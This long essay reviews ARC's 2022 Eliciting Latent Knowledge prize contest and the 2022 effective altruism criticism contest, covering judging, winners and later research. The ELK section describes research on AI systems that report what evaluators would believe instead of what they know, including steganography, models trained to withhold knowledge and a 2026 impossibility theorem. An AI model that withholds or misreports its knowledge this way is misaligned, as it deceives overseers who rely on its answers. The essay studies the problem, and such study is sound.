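The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted before January 14. It paid out $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

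No prize exceeded $20,000, although the top prize was $50,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, near the bottom of the advertised range. Under the contest's rules, this means ARC saw no entry that was both new to it and either promising enough or hard enough to break to earn the top prize.

Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that ARC's researchers had not seen before, and the number and quality of the submissions surprised them. But most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered at a high level, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected. The contest's design probably contributed to this similarity, because entrants had to start from one long ARC report that already sketched several strategies, and the rules warned that better training data alone would probably not be enough.

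ARC also admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls and to "slightly inconsistent standards" between the two halves of the contest. It apologized for any mistakes but did not plan to correct them, for lack of time. More than 160 of the 197 proposals arrived after the first-round cutoff.

Some entrants wanted to know more about why they had lost. In the rules, ARC said it would try to answer rough outlines with a line on whether they might qualify, but warned that it could run out of time. One entrant, who had no background in AI safety, later wrote on LessWrong that ARC had replied briefly to their comments about the experience of taking part but had not mentioned their analysis. ARC did not answer a follow-up, and the entrant could not tell whether the work contained an error or was too confused to be worth correcting. Another reader then reviewed it and pointed out several problems, including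 that it treated every situation as equally likely when the contest was about the worst one. Someone else posted a losing proposal under the results and asked where it had gone wrong.

Even a winner could have trouble getting a proposal understood. An anonymous entrant called P, who had won $10,000, argued under the results that another of their proposals had no known counterexample. An ARC researcher debated it with P for several rounds before realizing they had been reading the wrong submission. After reading the right one, the researcher thought it was more promising than similar proposals that steganography defeats, and could only outline a counterexample. An entry's prize in this kind of contest depends on whether the person looking for counterexamples reads it correctly, which is hard for a tiny organization with 197 entries to ensure.

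ARC sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into families and published a counterexample for each, so most losing entrants could look up how ideas like theirs fail.

### ELK since the contest

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. When the results came out, Xu still put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three. Nobody has found a solution, but researchers can now describe part of the difficulty much more exactly.

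Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that the AI itself considers most probable. If Y is the hidden fact and o is everything the AI observes, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where P stands for the AI's own beliefs. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable instead. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, and they label every training example correctly, but some code contains faults too subtle for them to see. A model that reports whether the code works and a model that reports what the engineers would say both get perfect scores. A training method that has no preference between perfect scorers may therefore produce either. If the engineers make mistakes that a model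 can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every model that scores as well as possible is then an evaluation simulator.

The theorem proves the worry that started ARC's game, but only for methods that judge a model by its behavior. It shows that these methods can fail, not how often they do. It also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, whereas ARC built all its counterexamples on cases where they divide it differently. ARC guessed in 2022 that a solution would need to "open up the black box" and reward something about the model's internal structure, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. One commenter on the contest results thought ARC had made such a solution harder to find by requiring a method that works for every possible model. The commenter argued that training data never determines a model completely, so a solution has to rely on some knowledge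 of the model's structure, which a method that general can't do.

Researchers are also testing methods that might work in practice even if they don't survive every counterexample. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that signals inside a language model can reveal whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. Its method trains a model under oversight of varying quality, with a label telling the model how good the oversight is, and then asks for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. Some contest entrants proposed something very similar in 2022. ARC's counterexample was that the training data never includes an ideal evaluator, so the model has to guess what that label means and may guess wrong. The objection still seems sound, but only experiments can show how often models guess wrong. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for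 Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still call ELK a key problem and train models to withhold what they know so that others can test ways to extract it.

ARC now tries to explain, mechanism by mechanism, why a neural network behaves as it does. Such an explanation might show that a model gives truthful answers only when its inputs look like training. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives the group about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Jacob Hilton, its vice president of research, won $10,000 in the first round of the ELK contest and shared another $5,000. His joining ARC is a good outcome for a contest meant partly to find researchers, although he might have joined without it.

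The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since offered money for more precisely defined problems. A contest on filling in the missing entries of a matrix produced no complete solution, and ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500. In 2026 ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for algorithms that estimate the average output of small, randomly generated neural networks. A footnote to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central" to its research.

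Entrants in the new contest compete to get the lowest measured error within a limit on computation. ARC uses its own taste only to award a separate prize for its favorite algorithmic idea. It warns that entrants could easily tamper with the program that counts their computation, and it holds them responsible for making sure that their entries don't.

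## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest

Entrants to the EA criticism contest, which opened in June 2022, could criticize anything in the movement, from its moral philosophy to its hiring. This scope was broader than ARC's single technical question, and no list of counterexamples could cover it, so the organizers recruited a panel of judges and asked them which entries had changed their minds.

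### The rules

Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Monrad organized the contest, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) administered it. Vaintrob managed content for the EA Forum at CEA, Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving, which advises donors. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, through its regranting program, which let selected outsiders direct some of the fund's grants.

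Entrants had until September 1. Work published since the first notice on March 25 also counted, so nobody had to delay publishing a finished critique until the rules came out.

Vaintrob and colleagues wanted judges to ask how much an entry had changed their minds about something important. A loss of confidence counted, even if the judge still held the belief. For example, an entry would have done well if it took a judge from 90 percent sure that a program works to 60 percent. Oddly, a correct criticism gets little credit under this test from a judge who already agrees with it. The test also favors subjects the judges have never thought hard about, since beliefs about those subjects are the easiest to change.

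The organizers added seven virtues to look for, and did not expect any entry to have all of them:

- *Critical.* The entry questions some part of EA's theory or practice.
- *Important.* The issue affects how much good the movement can do.
- *Constructive and action-relevant.* Where possible, the author recommends a specific and realistic change.
- *Transparent and legible.* The author explains their expertise, methods and confidence, which makes the piece easy to argue with.
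- *Aware.* The author has looked for existing replies to the argument.
- *Novel.* The argument is new, or the author presents a familiar one in a new way.
- *Focused.* The author makes a few arguments about particular texts, decisions or claims.

The March draft by Lizka and colleagues listed only four of these criteria: critical, important, novel and constructive. A commenter worried that requiring novelty would discourage people from rechecking old work, or make them strain to look original. In the June rules, the organizers emphasized novelty less and invited people to translate existing criticisms for an EA audience. Another commenter had asked for a list of the best critiques so far, so that entrants wouldn't repeat them, and the organizers published a companion guide with examples.

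Top entries would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honorable mentions $1,000. Anyone who pointed the judges to a winning piece by an author who hadn't entered would get 5 percent of the prize, which the organizers hoped would bring in work from outside the movement. The organizers also offered to help find advance funding for projects too large to do unpaid, and to forward critiques to the people who most needed to read them.

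The organizers said they might also pay $100,000 for outstanding work that looked likely to change the movement's course very significantly, but nobody received that prize. Three authors shared $65,000 in top prizes, seven runners-up shared $35,000 and 20 honorable mentions shared $20,000, which adds up to the full $120,000. The organizers counted 31 winning entries because one top winner had submitted two.

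### Fourteen judges and 341 entries

The panel began with 13 members, including the organizers, and then one left and two joined. Several judges worked for CEA or sat on its board, and another was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, but the panel also included a pseudonymous blogger and a law student.

The contest received 341 entries, more than the organizers had expected. About 45 were ineligible, mostly because they predated March, and about 60 became finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes. Every entry got at least two, which left only about 100 votes for further opinions. Entries that won $5,000 or more had at least four votes each, but some honorable mentions had just two. Two of the 14 judges, Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, gave more than a quarter of all the scores.

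The judges did not settle all their disagreements, and they chose not to require a consensus. Suppose four judges score one entry 9, 9, 2 and 2, and all give another a 6. The second has the higher average, but the first may have persuaded two judges of something important. The organizers worried that vetoes, or a preference for entries that satisfied everybody, would steer the money toward uncontroversial work, so they let an entry win if it had strong advocates, especially if it challenged EA's basic framework. A prize therefore shows only that some judges thought an entry valuable, and the organizers warned readers not to take it as an endorsement by the whole panel.

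Judges recused themselves when they had a conflict of interest. They could not all do so for Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, because every judge had a stake in the contest it criticized. At least one stepped aside, and the rest awarded the piece $1,000. They liked its list of 21 assumptions behind the contest, though many of them disagreed with the list. Recusal can address loyalty to an employer, but it does little to answer the charge that judges who share a worldview will prefer criticism they find comfortable.

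The organizers published what they liked and disliked about nearly every winning entry but did not plan to contact the losers. One losing entrant suspected that nobody had read their submission. They had attached a note about two typos on an EA website, and only one had since disappeared. This is weak evidence, since the judges had no duty to pass on typos, but an entrant who got no feedback had little other evidence.

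### Rebuilding GiveWell's spreadsheet

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two essays. Bates builds cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company and was new to EA. Bates came to the EA Forum through a mention of the contest on Astral Codex Ten, so the movement would very probably not have received these essays without the contest.

In *A critical review of GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model*, Bates examined the spreadsheet that GiveWell uses to compare charities and built a new version. Bates found few errors, and almost none that changed a conclusion, but the model's structure had worse problems. Outside data entered the calculation at many levels, and some cells contained typed-in numbers where a user would expect a formula. Someone could change an assumption without realizing that part of the model had not updated. Bates pointed out that anyone with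 a few years in the industry could have told GiveWell about these problems. GiveWell publishes almost everything in the model, yet nobody in EA had raised them.

Bates mainly criticized GiveWell for not measuring its uncertainty. GiveWell's model produced a best guess for each charity, with no systematic way to see how wrong that guess might be or whether the error would matter. The second essay shows how health economists handle such uncertainty.

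The simplest method is to change one number and see how the result changes. People who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly spend some of it on durable goods such as tools and furniture. GiveWell assumed that these goods keep 20 percent of their value after ten years, but admitted that it was extremely uncertain about the figure. Bates tried 0 percent and 100 percent, and the estimated value of a donation changed by about a fifth. A donor can ignore such a change unless it alters which charity ranks first.

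A more efficient approach is to ask what value would change the decision. Preventing malaria seems to save some people who would have died of other causes, and GiveWell estimated that each malaria death prevented saves between 0.5 and 1 extra lives in this way. It did not apply this adjustment to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. Bates calculated that the foundation would overtake the leading charity in the model only if the figure exceeded 1.44. That is well above GiveWell's range, so ranking the two charities doesn't require a more precise estimate. Bates later accepted that GiveWell had a good reason to leave the adjustment out.

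Bates also varied many inputs at once, each within its own range, and found that any charity in the comparison except GiveDirectly could come out as the most cost-effective. GiveWell's rule of thumb was that a charity should do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. Bates thought this rule indefensible because it would reject a charity that was almost certain to do 9.9 times as much good in favor of one whose estimate of 10 was very uncertain.

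A model that includes uncertainty can also show how much to spend on reducing it. Suppose a donor has $10 million. Charity A does 100 units of good per $1,000. Charity B does either 80 or 140, with equal chances, so it averages 110 and the donor should choose it. If a study revealed the truth about B first, the donor would pick A in the bad case and B in the good one, for an average of 120. The donor should therefore be willing to spend up to about $830,000 of the $10 million on that study. Bates used this kind of reasoning to estimate that repeating an influential trial of deworming would be worth $500,000 to GiveWell. But Bates had set the ranges by putting a "finger in the air", so these results illustrate the method and are not reliable advice about charities.

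An outside expert told the judges that the rebuilt model was a gift to GiveWell, since this kind of work is tedious and often thankless. The organizers had predicted a shortage of such work. The judges could not tell whether GiveWell's recommendations should change, and some thought Bates exaggerated in calling the missing uncertainty analysis an extremely severe error. The judges also doubted that the lessons would carry over to parts of EA that rely less on measurement. Bates's own results suggest a further limit, because the inputs that mattered most were often moral questions that a trial can't settle, such as how many years of life are worth a doubling of someone's income.

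### Doubts about an AI forecast

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a critique of the biological anchors report, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would transform the world. Lin wrote it in April 2022 and later shared it as *A review of the Bio Anchors report*.

Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. For one estimate of the computation, Cotra assumed that developers can train a network roughly as powerful as a human brain using something like today's methods. Another uses all the computation that evolution performed on the way to human intelligence, about 10^41 operations. That figure serves as an upper limit because developers could in principle rerun evolution on a computer if everything else failed.

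Lin questioned both. To rerun evolution, developers have to choose a set of possible designs to search. If the set is too small, it may not contain any design that works, and if it is too large, the search may never find one, even with far more than 10^41 operations. Evolution's set contained brains, but nobody knows how to describe that set, and without a description the figure is no longer a safe upper limit.

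Lin also doubted whether the designs of 2022 could scale up to human-level intelligence. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network of a simple kind can approximate almost any function, but training may not find the function people want. For example, a simple network trained only on sums below 100 may not learn to add 99 and 1, even though it is large enough to represent the rule for addition.

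A reader objected that this technical argument covers only the simplest networks, and that other designs behave very differently. Lin agreed, but said the review had never claimed to prove that other designs would fail. Another reader searched Cotra's report for the theorem and couldn't find it, so Lin may have been rebutting an argument Cotra didn't make. The doubt about existing designs also looks weaker today than it did in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The point about evolution has held up better, because it doesn't depend on how well any particular design performs.

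It is unclear how much the point about evolution should change forecasts. One critic of the review thought the whole dispute came down to intuition. According to this critic, Lin put the chance that the brain uses some special design beyond the reach of both methods at about 50 percent and Cotra put it at 10 percent, while the critic considered 5 percent generous. The judges similarly complained that Lin showed where the argument had gaps but did not help people who have to make decisions before anyone fills them. Other writers have since tried to quantify such objections. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the 10^41 figure and offers an alternative based on thermodynamics.

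### Ethics without a scale of value

The philosophical winner, Lukas Gloor, also received $20,000, for an entry on population ethics, which deals with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Philosophers usually begin with an axiology, a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. If happiness is good in itself, for example, then a world with more happy people is better, other things equal, and humanity has a strong reason to make sure they are born. Much of the case for longtermism depends on this kind of reasoning.

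Gloor argues that things are good because they matter to someone's interests or goals, and that nothing is good in itself. Gloor borrows the philosopher Johann Frick's comparison between having a child and making a promise. A person who makes a promise should keep it, but nobody has a duty to make lots of promises just to keep them. Similarly, people who create someone have reasons to see that this person's life goes well, but that doesn't mean they had a reason to create the person.

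A donor might have to choose between curing sick people now and making it likelier that billions of happy people will live in the distant future. The sick want the cure. The future people would be glad to exist, but if they never do, nobody will have missed anything. Gloor thinks both perspectives are legitimate and that there is no neutral way to weigh them against each other. Everyone has to follow a minimal morality, which Gloor sums up as "don't be a jerk". Beyond that, people who want to devote their lives to doing good must decide for themselves what this means, much as an athlete can take fitness to mean sprinting or running marathons. One altruist may focus on people who already exist, another on creating happy lives, and a third on preventing miserable ones.

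This changes a standard argument about person-affecting views, which hold that ethics is mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway. Critics say these views give poor answers about which new people to create. Gloor replies that someone with such a view has already decided to put existing people first, so it's no surprise that the view offers less guidance about creating new ones. On assumptions Gloor finds plausible, all but the strongest forms of longtermism still hold, but longtermism loses some of its advantage over the alternatives.

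The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes that some outcomes are better than others regardless of anyone's goals. Gloor acknowledges proposing a new framework for reasoning, so people who start from the old one can reject the proposal without contradicting themselves. One judge, who is not a consequentialist, thought the argument identified the central reason longtermist reasoning can reach absurd conclusions. The panel as a whole found the piece ambitious but abstract, and wanted some discussion of whether the framework would help people.

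### Judo and an anonymous audit

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, wrote the runner-up that the judges seem to have quoted most. He described a habit called EA judo. For example, a critic might object that EA buys bed nets and ignores the political causes of poverty, and a member might answer that if political reform does more good, then EA recommends it. This kind of answer is consistent with EA's principles and turns any valid objection into an argument for the movement. But the critic was objecting to how the movement spends its money, and the answer can leave that spending unchanged.

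Several judges had used the phrase more than once since reading the essay. This is a modest influence, since naming a bad habit may not stop it, but the name lets critics object more quickly. The topic page *Criticism of effective altruism*, last edited in May 2025, still lists the essay as further reading.

Three of the seven runners-up examined particular organizations. One assessed Animal Charity Evaluators, and another, by Nuño Sempere, examined the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. Sempere estimated that this money did less good than the foundation's grants in global health, asked the foundation why it had made the grants, and was only partly satisfied with the answer. His essay then suggests a range of possible motives, and at least one judge thought this part insinuated more than the evidence supported.

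The third, *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, by an anonymous author, criticizes CEA, which was running the contest. It reviews years of projects and finds too few staff, too little evaluation of results and poor public communication. The judges praised its thoroughness and fairness but found the recommendations rather generic, and noted that many of the problems dated from a turbulent period at CEA that had since ended.

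One of the projects was EA Ventures, which tried to match new charities with donors. The author suspected that it had failed because no donor had committed any money. A commenter agreed that this was a large part of the problem but objected to the suggestion that the project was underhanded. The launch announcement had openly described it as a way to introduce donors to vetted projects, at no risk to the donors. The author had the main fact right but, if the commenter is correct, was unfair about the motive. Outsiders who work from public documents will often have difficulty judging motives.

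### The rest of the entries

Gavin Leech read 170 entries, half the total, and wrote a retrospective. Leech thought the contest was great overall and found dozens of new points, but most entrants repeated points that others had already made, some of which dated back to 2011. Leech gave three possible explanations for the repetition: EA may not respond to its critics, critics may not read one another, or there may be only a few broad objections to make and everyone eventually arrives at them.

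Academic entrants' criticisms were the most out of date. Leech complained that almost all of them were attacking the EA of about 2015, before the movement turned toward the long-run future. Some criticized a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Singer as if that were the same as criticizing EA. The rules had asked entrants to check for existing replies, but an entrant could do that conscientiously and still criticize an outdated version of EA.

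Many other suggestions would have made EA more like ordinary charity. Leech saw some merit in them individually but thought that adopting them all would destroy the movement. A surprising number of entrants wanted to split EA into one half working on present problems and another working on the distant future. Leech expected this to worsen groupthink among longtermists and make the other half more like an average charity. Someone who had written a post about splitting EA disagreed, and pointed out that the post's readers had been divided. Leech thought the fairest criticism was that EA's choice of causes depends on very uncertain philosophical questions, and that its members don't act as if they knew this.

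Leech left out examples to avoid being mean, which makes these generalizations hard to check. The retrospective also contains a mistake that shows how heavy the judges' workload was. Leech dismissed one entry's argument by comparing it to a similar one by the physicist David Deutsch. When the entry's author asked about the connection, Leech admitted confusing two concepts and blamed the mistake on trying to recall one of 170 entries.

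Some good entries did not win prizes. An essay on how EA recruits new members, by someone who had considered joining and decided not to, fell just below the prize threshold. Leech thought it should have won a prize and begged people to reread it. Another reader reported that it had changed their mind more than any other post on the subject, which is the effect the contest was meant to reward.

### Replies and follow-ups

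The organizers wrote that criticism is useful only if it leads to changes. They had hoped to meet with winners to discuss how to make those changes, and they asked people to report if an entry changed their minds or actions.

GiveWell gave the most specific answers and soon opened its own contest. A judge noted that Max Dalton, who ran CEA at the time, had acknowledged the benefit of holding important public organizations to account. His reply was gracious, but agreeing that scrutiny is useful takes much less effort than changing how a project works.

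The judges also gave $1,000 to an unpublished critique by Sempere, who had sent it directly to the organization concerned and convinced the judges that keeping it private would produce a better result. They encouraged Sempere to report within 12 months on how the organization had addressed it, or to publish it if its core claims were still unanswered. This was sensible because an organization may find it easier to fix a problem when it doesn't have to defend itself in public. But it depended on Sempere's goodwill. The judges did not name the organization, so outsiders could not check whether it had done anything.

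Leech wanted a public list of valid criticisms, called the EA Bug Tracker after the lists of known faults that software developers keep. It would have shown which criticisms people kept repeating because nobody had dealt with them. When Leech announced the plan, only a teaser was available.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a health researcher, collected data to follow up an entry that won $1,000 for arguing that EA encouraged people to become vegan without warning them about the nutritional risks. The judges had wanted an estimate of the harm. Van Nostrand got a grant from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to test people's blood for deficiencies, treat any she found and test again. Each initial test cost about $613. By an early update, five people had ordered tests and two had results. Only one of those two was vegan, and that person had one of the deficiencies Van Nostrand expected.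 One case is almost no evidence of how common the problem is, but the plan could settle the question, which most entries could not do for the issues they raised. It had already persuaded Leech, a vegan for ten years, that the movement's message about diet was wrong and had plausibly done some harm.

Leech suggested that the winners might seem to have little effect because a fundamental challenge rarely changes anyone's mind on first reading. Under this theory, readers pay slightly more attention the next time the issue comes up, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten the original essay. Leech's example was a 2012 argument between some Marxists and 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have believed. The theory is plausible for individuals, but it makes the contest impossible to evaluate because it predicts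 the same lack of visible results whether or not the essays worked.

### No second contest

As of late 2026, CEA has not repeated the contest. FTX, the source of the prize money, collapsed in November 2022. The judges had chosen the winners more than a month earlier, although a forum user who later asked whether there would be more prizes for red teaming EA had the impression that FTX's involvement had shut the contest down. Another round would have needed a new sponsor, but $120,000 is small by the standards of EA's remaining funders, so the loss of FTX can't be the whole reason there hasn't been one.

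## Did the judges favor comfortable criticism?

The charge against the 2022 contest is that the movement offered money for criticism of itself, appointed its own members as judges, asked critics to be constructive, and gave the largest award to someone who had rebuilt a spreadsheet. No judge had to give up a basic belief, and the movement could then cite the $120,000 in prizes as proof that it was open-minded. On this view, the contest was worse than useless because it persuaded people that somebody had dealt with the deepest objections when nobody had.

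Mowshowitz made the most detailed version of this charge in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which he published while the contest was still open.

### What Mowshowitz heard in the call

His evidence was the wording of the announcement. He thought a potential entrant would conclude from it that EA wanted people to question its tactics and, for the most part, its strategy, but not its assumptions. He didn't think the organizers had deliberately discouraged anyone, and he granted that a literal reader would find little wrong with what they wrote.

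He loved the main test, which asked how far an entry had changed a judge's mind about something important. But the judges also promised to look out for seven virtues, which he thought unnecessary, because once an entry has changed someone's mind, it doesn't matter whether it also has the features that usually help. He compared two teachers who set an essay on population ethics. One wants a justified view and mentions that it will probably take four or five pages. The other takes off marks for the wrong margins, so the students will make sure their margins are right.

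The definition of "critical" bothered Mowshowitz because most of it explains that an entry doesn't have to disagree with its target. He took this as a preference for pieces that look like scrutiny but end in agreement. He would have asked for a piece that challenges an important theory or practice, and accepted that a critic who found nothing wrong would lose out. This is his least convincing reading, because the clause addresses a worry about biased critics that commenters had raised in March. Mowshowitz also saw the risk of bias, but thought a criticism contest should accept it.

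Mowshowitz's objection to the word "constructive" was stronger. The organizers wrote that pointing out a problem was fine and that suggesting a concrete improvement was even better. Mowshowitz recognized in this a common way of silencing people, in which nobody may tell the boss about a problem without also bringing a solution. Finding out where a plan fails is a different job from repairing it. He worried most about critics whose honest recommendation is to stop, because he thought they would read the call and conclude that the judges wanted a small fix.

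Mowshowitz also listed 21 assumptions he believed the contest took for granted. Some are philosophical, such as utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) and the idea that people shouldn't value themselves or their families above strangers. Others concern the movement's practices, such as distributing money through grant applications and trying to convert people. He agreed with four of the 21, strongly disagreed with 13, and thought EA took the remaining four too far. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, Leech was impressed by the list, found only two errors in it, and put the essay among the best entries Leech disagreed with.

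But the essay doesn't argue against any of the 13. Mowshowitz wrote that making the case properly would take a lot of time and that anyone seemed unlikely to reward it. One reader, who seemed willing to be persuaded, complained that Mowshowitz had hinted at useful criticism without making it.

Mowshowitz was almost certain how the wording had affected him but less sure how it had affected others. A little evidence suggests he wasn't alone. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* quotes a reader called Kronopath, who considered entering but was put off for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. Another forum user later recalled wanting to write a fundamental critique in 2022 but doubting, because of Mowshowitz's essay, that the judges would welcome it. The essay may therefore have discouraged some of the people Mowshowitz most wanted to hear from.

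The timetable may also have favored comfortable criticism. A contributor to *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022), which Mowshowitz compiled, pointed out that excellent older criticism couldn't win, and argued that criticism written to the judges' schedule was more likely to share EA's basic assumptions and fiddle with details. This seems right. Someone can check a citation in a free weekend, but a rival view of charity may take ten years to develop, and anyone who has done that work has probably published it already.

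Leech also noticed that the contest had accidentally led people to present ordinary disagreements and small improvements as "capital-c Criticisms", which made some entries sound more hostile than they were.

### Cardinals and pastors

The panel also drew complaints. In a comment on the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues, a forum user called One-time pad asked what share of the judges were longtermists, and predicted that they would pay people for "parroting back the status quo". Leech replied that a better question was how rational the judges were, meaning how often they changed their minds in response to different kinds of arguments. Leech also mentioned having been a socialist and having enjoyed classes on Nietzsche and Derrida. This sort of assurance is of little use to an entrant, and Leech wasn't sure anything would convince a skeptic.

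Moorhouse wanted insiders as judges for their knowledge of the subject and to show that major EA organizations had a stake in the contest. Mowshowitz thought insiders could apply the main test, whether an argument changed minds in EA, because only people in EA can report that. But he thought their existing beliefs would shape their answers when they also had to decide whether an entry was constructive or important.

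Kronopath illustrated the objection with a hypothetical essay contest in which the Catholic Church asks about its own sins, defines sin by the teachings of Jesus, and appoints cardinals as judges. Anyone who thinks the teachings are wrong would stay away. Alexander replied with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism and hopes to hear that he sings off-key or that the church picnic runs out of food. If somebody tells him that God doesn't exist, he may fairly answer that he wanted another kind of criticism, as long as he said so beforehand and has thought responsibly about God at some point.

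That would be a good defense of a contest about how well EA runs its projects, but this one also invited criticism of EA's theory, and Vaintrob and colleagues told newcomers that broad criticisms were welcome. Alexander admitted he hadn't checked exactly what the organizers wanted. A contest that invites people who reject EA's theory to compete needs at least one judge who can imagine giving them a prize.

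One judge held what they called minority views for EA, describing themselves as leftist and non-consequentialist, meaning that they don't judge acts only by their results. This judge basically agreed with Mowshowitz and would have framed the contest differently. They had doubted that it would attract thoughtful foundational criticism, but were pleasantly surprised and became more optimistic about the format.

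This judge most regretted the lack of well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists. The loudest online critics hadn't entered, which didn't surprise the judge, because people who want EA to disappear have no reason to improve it. The judge also thought a losing entry on demographics and power in EA deserved at least $5,000. The entry examined how GiveWell decides the relative moral worth of different benefits, and recommended sharing such decisions more democratically. This is the opinion of one person who read far fewer entries than Leech. But the judge had no reason to protect the majority's philosophy, and their main complaint was about criticism that nobody had submitted.

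### Racism, ketamine and the orbit of Mercury

Alexander thought the charge was backwards. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, he observed that when a writer says an organization welcomes criticism, readers expect to hear next that the welcome is fake. Because they would believe this whether or not it was true, he thought they should be especially careful before accepting it.

Alexander then used his own profession, psychiatry, as an example. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting was full of sessions on racism, bias and hierarchy in the field, and psychiatrists would eagerly agree with a visitor who raised these subjects. But if the visitor asked why they prescribe s-ketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine, the same people might take offense. The question is technical and challenges nothing fundamental, but it implies that a particular doctor is failing particular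 patients. Alexander concluded that people are more comfortable with sweeping criticism than with specific criticism.

Mowshowitz answered that the sessions were a performance, and that the same talks could be found at another profession's conference. If a speaker questioned psychiatry as a whole, he wrote, people would look at them funny and find a way to ignore them. This is a good answer because Alexander had compared a specific complaint with a sweeping one that psychiatrists already accepted, whereas audiences normally reject foundational objections.

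The results don't neatly fit either account of what the panel couldn't tolerate. It gave $5,000 each to Nielsen and Tyler Alterman for broad criticism. It also gave $5,000 to Sempere's review of criminal justice grants, which made identifiable people look bad and was Alexander's own example of a critique that upset people. The organizers' rule against vetoes probably helped all three.

But Alterman's prize is weaker evidence of the panel's openness than it looks. Alterman describes getting drawn into a version of consequentialism that takes over a person's whole life, and then getting out of it. Someone in that state enjoys everyday goods only because they are useful, and so gets less from them, much as reading a favorite book to get a good grade spoils it. But the judges noted that even hardcore consequentialists can accept this warning, since the habit also makes those goods less useful.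 They were not persuaded by Alterman's alternative vision for EA.

Mowshowitz set up a prediction market on whether his essay would win at least a second prize. It won $1,000, one tier lower. He later called the essay "largely a failed experiment" that had in a sense proved its point by winning a lesser prize but had not changed minds, and he wrote that he wouldn't bother writing it again. Probably only a large prize would have counted against his point, since winning nothing would have looked like rejection and $1,000 looked like token recognition.

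Leech's theory that fundamental criticism works slowly may also explain winners that don't seem fundamental. Leech accepted that the judges' weaknesses played a part too, but a smaller one. Even if the theory is right, slow influence can leave critics without credit. In a comment under the contest announcement, Leech wrote that EA had moved toward its early socialist critics. Another commenter replied that, if so, EA had failed to acknowledge its mistakes, which might discourage critics. Leech thought that sounded right, but pointed out that nobody decides that a movement will shift, so nobody is clearly responsible for giving credit.

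### Counting the winners

In April 2025 a forum user called Yarrow went through the summaries of the winning entries and posted a count under *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (Vandaele, 2025). Yarrow was looking for criticism that a skeptical outsider would make, or that might make a member consider leaving. Four of the 31 entries qualified: Nielsen's notes, Alterman's essay, abrahamrowe's list of critiques worth writing, and an essay on disillusionment with EA by an author called Helen. Together they won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. Yarrow did not count Mowshowitz's essay, because it criticizes the contest rather than EA, and made no claim about the quality of the other 27.

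A count based on what each entry disputes comes out differently. Gloor's essay on population ethics probably won't make anyone leave EA, but it rejects the scale of value that much longtermist reasoning depends on. Helen's might, but its advice, such as keeping up connections outside EA, is about how to live with the movement and doesn't challenge its aims. The judges' summaries support a rough classification like this:

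| What the entry mainly disputes | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| EA's aims or basic assumptions | 7 | $34,000 |
| A philosophical argument or method that some members use | 6 | $6,000 |
| A particular estimate, forecast or technical concept | 8 | $54,000 |
| The work of one organization | 4 | $16,000 |
| How members and funders behave | 6 | $10,000 |

The top row contains Gloor, Nielsen, Alterman, Mowshowitz and three winners of $1,000. Of those three, Richard Pettigrew presented arguments against ranking risky choices only by their average value, and Spencer Greenberg argued that many members' commitment to EA conflicts with their belief that there are no objective moral truths. Étienne Fortier-Dubois proposed that EA has a blind spot about beauty. Leech had always considered complaints about EA's aesthetics incredibly shallow, but listed this essay first among those that had changed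 Leech's mind.

By this count, foundational criticism won 23 percent of the places and 28 percent of the money. Gloor's prize makes up most of that money, and without it the share would be 14 percent. Several entries could fit in more than one row. For instance, Michael Plant's review of how Open Philanthropy chooses causes is in the second row but also examines one organization's work. On either count, the panel rewarded some foundational criticism but gave most of the money to other entries.

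### Two near misses and the FTX test

The losing entries are at least as informative. One is *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, the essay on recruitment that Leech had wanted to win. Leech concluded from it that recruiters who don't specialize in a cause alienate the people some fields need most, and that EA probably shouldn't send out untrained recruiters with a prewritten conclusion. This was uncomfortable for people who run EA groups. But the essay accepts EA's aims and argues for better recruitment, so its loss is poor evidence that the judges were protecting their assumptions.

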